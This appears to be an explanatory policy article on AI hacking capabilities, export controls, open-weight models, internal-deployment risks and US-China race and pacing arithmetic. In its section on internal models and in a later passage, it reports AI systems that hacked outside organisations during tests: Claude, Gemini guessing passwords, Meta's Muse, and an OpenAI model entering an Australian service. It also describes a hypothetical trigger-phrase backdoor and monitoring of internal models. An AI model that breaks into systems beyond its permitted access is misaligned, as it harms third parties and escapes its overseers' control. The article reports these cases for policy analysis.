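The Chinese government may set a stricter limit. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. General models such as K3.1 Pro can also find vulnerabilities, so the final wording could affect developers who publish weights.

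### Mythos, Fable and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at hacking, was too good at it for a broad release, and offered it only to selected companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. The companies were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. On 9 June Anthropic released another model, Fable 5, to the public. Fortune describes it as based on Mythos 5, which stayed restricted.

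Restricting access to a model can shrink a developer's lead, and it doesn't always keep unauthorized users out. Amodei has said that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to the company, reports that members of a Discord group gained access to Mythos Preview on the first day. However, a company that hosts its model can shut intruders out once it notices them.

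The programme gives defenders a head start that lasts until open models catch up. Britain's AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. AISI called their growing abilities "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". On some tests the head start was even shorter. In August, about two months after Mythos 5 launched, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored it at reproducing known software flaws.

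Building a working attack on well-defended software is harder. TechInformed reports on a test with 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The strongest comparison models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. CAISI based its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on this test alone, so it gives the estimate a wide margin of error, but a difference of 20 to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

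On 12 June at 5:21 p.m., three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that any foreign person, even inside the United States, would need an export licence to use either model. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*.

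Officials feared that certain prompts could get Fable 5 to give information useful for cyberattacks. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said officials had misunderstood a possible jailbreak and called the order disproportionate. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Geek, summarising Politico, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look harder for risks, cooperate with the government on new releases and report malicious activity. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's general products, but Mythos 5 returned only to a vetted set of American organisations.

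If the danger was real, keeping control of the model was useful, because the government could withdraw it in an evening and return it once the faulty safeguard was repaired. But customers lost the model for nearly three weeks over a misunderstanding if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak. Foreign customers in particular learned that an American official could cut them off without notice. Fifteen days after Fable's return, Moonshot launched K3, a model that nobody can take back from users who have a copy.

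Anthropic has voluntarily paused general releases until it is better at catching misuse. The pause covers some of its frontier models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and Anthropic has given no end date. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks before the announcement, so customers have lost only the prospect of a stronger model.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's hold, by contrast, is meant to keep a model from people who would misuse it. Withholding a model is effective against misuse by people, but much less effective against a model that misbehaves by itself.

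### Strong models that stay inside the company

Staff may give an unreleased model wide access to the company's code and computers, and ask it to help train its successor. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) judges that a misaligned model is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through such internal use than through customers' use. Anthropic's protections include automated monitoring, isolated environments, checks on code changes and a review before staff may use a new model.

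AI developers' staff can have access to much more capable models than the public does. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Some of these models may have become Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after METR's report. Even if they did, the model from July had existed for at least three months before any customer could use it.

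METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had not yet finished the two later models at that point.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people, who describe a gap between AI's power and human control that is growing dangerously fast. According to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, some want to limit the strongest models to staff or a few outside users, while others consider even internal use very risky. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that keeping a model inside the company does not automatically make it safe.

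Several incidents in 2026 support this, because the models harmed outsiders during tests, without any customer's involvement. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. That is a low rate, but Anthropic had not noticed the attacks until the review. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords, and Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Meta's Muse hacked another company after a set-up error in a security test gave it internet access.

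Theft is another danger, because a stolen internal model would effectively be open-weight, without the preparation that a developer makes for a planned release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has therefore moved the training and use of its most sensitive models to highly restricted computing clusters.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative about how much Anthropic's research had sped up. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. A public release at least lets thousands of people find faults that a handful of evaluators missed.

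Chinese companies also have internal models, and much less is known about how they use them. For example, to measure the effect of its filter, Moonshot had to train a version of K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one it published. It still has that version unless it deleted the weights.

### Two arguments about security

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their main recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, are for the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop paying for them with cybersecurity grants.

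The chairmen worry that ordinary security checks may miss what a capable model can do. A developer could, in principle, train a model to write sound code but add a hidden flaw when a request contains a particular phrase. Tests that did not include the phrase would miss the flaw. Uren calls the report "handwavy" on this point, since any AI system, wherever it comes from, may have risks that are hard to detect. His account mentions no confirmed case of sabotage.

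DoorDash, one of the three companies the committees examined, treats everything its Chinese models produce as untrusted and uses overlapping safeguards. It also checks that model files match their digital fingerprints. A match shows that nobody has altered a file since its release, but not that the original was harmless. These precautions seem sufficient for a delivery company. The case for a ban is stronger in a power station or an intelligence agency, where one hidden flaw could do enormous damage and a hostile government would have a reason to plant one.

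The chairmen's other concern is dependence. Open weights create less of it than a foreign online service would, because a company keeps the version it has downloaded whatever Beijing or the developer decides, though it still depends on the developer for the next version. The programming-tool company Cursor, whose Composer 2 model builds on Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch, because SpaceX, which makes the rival Grok models, bought it in August.

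None of these measures would protect anyone from criminals who use open weights. If federal offices banned Chinese models, hackers could still download them. American open-weight models carry the same risk. The chairmen also propose a national programme for such models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. If the programme produced a strong model, Americans would have an alternative to Chinese suppliers, but attackers could use it too, and nobody could withdraw it.

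Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. In July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A small hospital or foreign government that may never qualify for Project Glasswing can still download Moonshot's Kimi. The House Committee on Homeland Security has asked whether a lack of good American open models forces defenders to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones.

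Both sides of the debate over open weights have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, while closed developers lose sales to free competitors. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the heads of American laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. Competition may explain some of the lobbying, but developers' inability to recall a dangerous open model would be a problem regardless of who profits.

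Whether open weights help defenders or attackers more depends largely on timing. Someone has to write a patch for each flaw and every user has to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one unpatched system. Defenders therefore benefit most if they get a new capability first and everyone else gets it after the patches are in place. Project Glasswing tries to arrange this, and Z.ai did so on a small scale when it gave security firms GLM-5.3 two weeks before releasing it to the public. Usually, however, how much time defenders get depends on how far open models trail closed ones. An American programme that closed that gap would give defenders less time, unless it also delayed its own releases.

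## What would happen if one side slowed

American officials usually reject a slowdown because they expect that Chinese laboratories would then overtake American ones. According to 80,000 Hours, the former Trump adviser David Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." In a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Dario Amodei wants a slowdown but thinks the American lead limits how long it can be. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". By that reasoning, a seven-month lead would allow a delay of almost seven months.

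These arguments assume that Chinese laboratories would keep their present speed whatever the Americans did. But Chinese laboratories learn from American models, methods and training data, and would have less to learn from if American laboratories slowed. *America First* argues that slowing American model development would therefore probably slow the development of open models elsewhere too. In December 2026 ChinaTalk concluded that the United States could probably slow down alone and stay ahead.

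ChinaTalk starts from an American lead of six or seven months, which it thinks would be 13 or 14 months if China could not follow American work. It then considers two policies for American companies. The first is to wait longer before releasing finished models. The second is to limit the compute they use or the research they hand over to AI.

### Longer delays before release

If American laboratories waited six months longer than they do now to release each new model but kept developing at full speed, Chinese laboratories would be learning from models six months older. ChinaTalk suggests that this could set them back about six months, in which case the gap between released models would hardly change.

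The calculation in the table uses a seven-month gap between released models, plus the two months that ChinaTalk thinks American companies already wait before releasing theirs.

| Effect of a six-month delay on Chinese laboratories | Gap between released models | Gap including unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| No delay (today) | 7 months | 9 months |
| Does not slow them | 1 month | 9 months |
| Slows them by 4 months | 5 months | 13 months |
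| Slows them by 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

A four-month slowdown fits best with the think tank IFP's estimate of a 13-month lead from compute alone, since losing access to American models should not put Chinese laboratories much more than 13 months behind. ChinaTalk's figure of six months would require Chinese laboratories to gain more from following American ones than IFP thinks, which ChinaTalk suspects they do.

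In all these cases the full American lead stays the same or grows, because the companies keep developing models internally. The delay would mainly reduce American companies' sales. If it did not slow Chinese laboratories at all, their models would be only a month behind the American ones on sale. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. Some could go to American hosting companies that run Chinese open-weight models.

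### Giving up compute

Limits on compute would slow development itself. Under IFP's rule, each doubling of compute adds about 3.25 months to a lead. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, their expected lead from compute would therefore fall from 13 months to 9.75.

The lead that would remain after copying depends on how the value of copying changes as the gap narrows. IFP's figure for distillation, 6.5 months, is half of the 13 months, so copying could be worth a fixed 6.5 months or half of any gap. The table shows the remaining lead in both cases.

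| Share of compute the Americans keep | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

Recovering half seems more realistic, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. In that case, giving up half of American compute would shorten the United States' lead by between one and a half and three and a quarter months, and it would still be ahead.

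But the same rule means cutting compute gains little time. Halving compute once would delay later American models by about 3.25 months, after which progress would continue at its old rate if compute grew as before. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two for safety research. To gain one year, American laboratories would have to cut their compute to about a thirteenth, which would use up nearly the whole advantage. So the United States can adopt a modest compute limit on its own without losing its advantage, but that would not provide the time Amodei wants.

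The effect of limits on automated research is harder to estimate in months. Eli Lifland's group estimated that making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. If China did not slow at all, the United States would lose roughly that much of its lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a narrower limit. The government would define in advance when automated research becomes too dangerous. Past that point, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

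### When the assumptions change

Distillation may put Chinese laboratories ahead of where they would otherwise be by perhaps three months, less than IFP estimates. More of their progress would then come from their own work, and an American slowdown would hold them back less. A release delay still would not shrink the full American lead, but it would add less to it.

If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying, the new American defences should widen the lead before either side slows down. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI hired testers to try to recover hidden reasoning and found that their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%. Programming is harder to protect. When a customer uses Claude to write software, the edits and tests usually run on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record every step and check whether the code works. A Chinese laboratory can train on those records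 without seeing any reasoning. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied most in programming, which is also the most useful area for automating AI research.

The lead would shrink if China had more chips, just as it would if America had fewer. If China doubled its compute while America's stayed the same, the expected lead would fall by 3.25 months. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria gives rough figures for October 2026 in Nvidia H100 equivalents: about a million Chinese-designed chips in China, almost another million that Chinese companies could access in foreign data centres, and more than thirty million in the United States.

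For now, China's supply of compute is more likely to shrink. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If Chinese laboratories lost that 45% and replaced none of it, they would fall back by about 0.86 of a doubling, or 2.8 months. That would nearly offset a halving of American compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has already told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models will slow.

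The loss will probably be smaller in practice. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles, and middlemen may find data centres in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts a larger effect from the rental rule alone, but it measures the lead in compute, and a six-month lead in compute need not mean a six-month lead in capability. It also questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

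Over a longer period China could make up the difference itself. It imported roughly 90 immersion lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, in each of 2024 and 2025. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft calculates that at this rate China could approach or match American AI chipmaking within a decade. If the two countries had equal compute, the United States would have no lead under IFP's rule. A slowdown would therefore put the United States at less of a disadvantage while China is short of chips than it might in the 2030s.

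AI self-improvement could upset these calculations. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two are equal only if both sides progress at the same steady speed. If all American laboratories had worked at double speed for the past seven months, as METR estimates Anthropic now does, they would have made 14 months of ordinary progress. A Chinese laboratory that is now where they were seven months ago would need 14 months at ordinary speed to reach their present level, even though the usual measure would show a gap of seven months.

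If the Americans stopped using AI in research and returned to ordinary speed while China reached double speed, China would gain one month of ordinary progress every month and catch up in 14 months. At one and a half times the ordinary speed, it would need 28 months. Unlike a single cut in compute, a ban on using AI in research reduces the American lead more the longer it lasts.

China is unlikely to accelerate that much on its own with a sixteenth of the compute, and as it caught up it would lose the benefit of following the leader. But if one laboratory fully automated its research and pulled ahead within weeks, even a month's lead could be decisive, and a rule based on past progress would be no guide.

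### The case against any slowdown

People who oppose any slowdown can cite this uncertainty to argue that the United States should not risk its lead. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* argues that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. If that is right, slowing too much could be an irreversible mistake.

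A lead also helps with defence. 80,000 Hours expects worrying capabilities in the most powerful American models to appear in Chinese models about six months later. If American laboratories slowed by three months and Chinese ones did not, defenders would have only three months with a new capability before Chinese models had it too. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

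These are good reasons to keep a lead, but they do not rule out every slowdown. *The free world must prevail* itself says that each month of lead matters for safety, because laboratories in a close race would feel forced to abandon caution. A lead provides that benefit only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down.

The size of the slowdown also matters. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would change the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. If that means losing 2% of American compute, it equals a loss of about three days under IFP's rule. "Every month counts" is therefore a serious objection to halving American compute but a poor one to audits and safety tests, unless they slow development far more than estimated.

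### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei wants as large a lead as possible, and Anthropic says in *2028* that tighter export controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP expects that the present compute advantage would give a lead close to the lower end of that range if Chinese laboratories could not copy American ones.

Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she visited Washington, several people told her the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. All year, measurements have shown Chinese models months behind, yet people have kept describing China as catching up.

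She thinks the reason is partly psychological. When the models themselves do not justify alarm, people point to other Chinese strengths, which she finds overstated or of little relevance:

- Some prominent researchers have returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But it lacks the advanced chips to turn more of that power into frontier models.
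- China collects a great deal of data on its citizens. But laboratories in both countries pretrain on much the same internet, of which only about 1.1% is in Chinese.

Qian is persuasive about the next year or two, the period that matters for pacing. Electricity and engineers could matter more over a decade, particularly if Brown is right about chipmaking. Wanting a larger lead than the measurements seem to require is also not always an excuse, because the measurements could be wrong.

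Policymakers could meet her objection by setting a minimum lead. Suppose they wanted to be sure of keeping a four-month lead and thought their estimate of the lead could be off by three months. A measured lead of seven months would leave them no room to slow down, and one of 13 months would let them slow down by six. Without a minimum, they could treat every gain in the lead as a reason to wait for a larger one. To choose the minimum, they would have to decide which capabilities the lead must cover, a question Bauschard raises. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming US advantage. That reaction would affect whether a larger lead made an agreement easier.

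### Export controls and the chance of an agreement

Supporters of a larger lead say it would help diplomacy. Fist and colleagues expect it to give the United States more leverage in international negotiations and more time to manage the risks. A government that expects to fall further behind might prefer a joint limit to losing the race.

Chinese officials see export controls as a breach of trust. After the American rule on rented chips, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said that the restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, says he thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger", as Amodei does, and then expect it to negotiate.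 He would start from what both countries stand to lose, though he concedes that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound.

So far the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the rule came out. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient but had "many options".

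This is limited evidence, because China concedes little by talking. A joint limit on capabilities would be a much larger concession, since it would preserve the American lead and leave China with a fraction of America's compute. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for chips in return, which is what Washington least wants to give. Export controls may therefore make China more interested in some agreement but make it harder to find terms both sides would accept.

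### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on the 21st. Xi's state visit to Washington ended four days later with an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it an "AI dialogue". Both governments said the next round would be in November.

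Neither president agreed to slow down. Before the summit, Trump wrote of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and said China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said only that AI must always remain under human control. Amodei has welcomed the planned channel for AI incidents.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, describing the American plans on 10 November, expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the round of talks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they had not said who would staff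 the channel, which incidents to report or what should happen after an alert.

The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the dialogue before the end of November, or said that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

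| Commitment | Public evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Both governments announced it in September | Whether the November round took place |
| Incident channel | Both governments announced it in September | Staff, reporting threshold, whether it works |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's account | Exact wording, what counts as "major", how to check |

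The reporting threshold is hard to set. In June an OpenAI model got into parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. The incident involved no Chinese system, but it showed what an American model might do to one. If Washington had to report every case like this, it would reveal its companies' weaknesses to a rival. If it reported only attacks on China, a warning might arrive too late. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

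### What either side could check

A joint limit would require much more trust than a hotline, because a government that secretly broke the limit could gain an advantage. How easily the other side could detect cheating depends on what the limit covers.

| What both sides limit | What they could check | What one side could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Release of new models | Launches and published weights | Use inside the company |
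| Size of training clusters | Chip sales, power use, visits to data centres | Smuggled chips, more efficient methods |
| Use of new models in AI research | Computer records and staff interviews | Work at undeclared sites |
| Autonomous military action | Written rules, perhaps joint exercises | What software does in a real operation |

Large clusters are the most promising of these. A hidden cluster of 2,000 H100 chips would need about four years to reach the training threshold in the American state laws. But developers can spread reinforcement learning over smaller sites more easily than pretraining. Better algorithms also let them do more with the same chips, so the two governments would have to keep lowering a compute limit to hold capabilities at the same level.

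Counting chips from outside is also unreliable. In April ChinaTalk estimated that China got more than a third of its AI compute from foreign data centres. By November, with a new model, it put the share at about a fifth. An error of that size would make it hard to prove that a country had broken a limit, so inspectors would need to visit data centres and see sales records.

Limits on self-improvement would need inspectors inside the companies. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. But only American companies are known to have admitted them, and neither government has offered to let in the other's inspectors. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. Until that technology exists, the two countries could more easily agree to limit what companies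 release than what they build.

The incident channel could provide a modest first test. Many AI incidents in 2026 eventually became public through company disclosures or the press. Each government could compare the alerts it receives with the incidents it later learns about to see how much the other left out.
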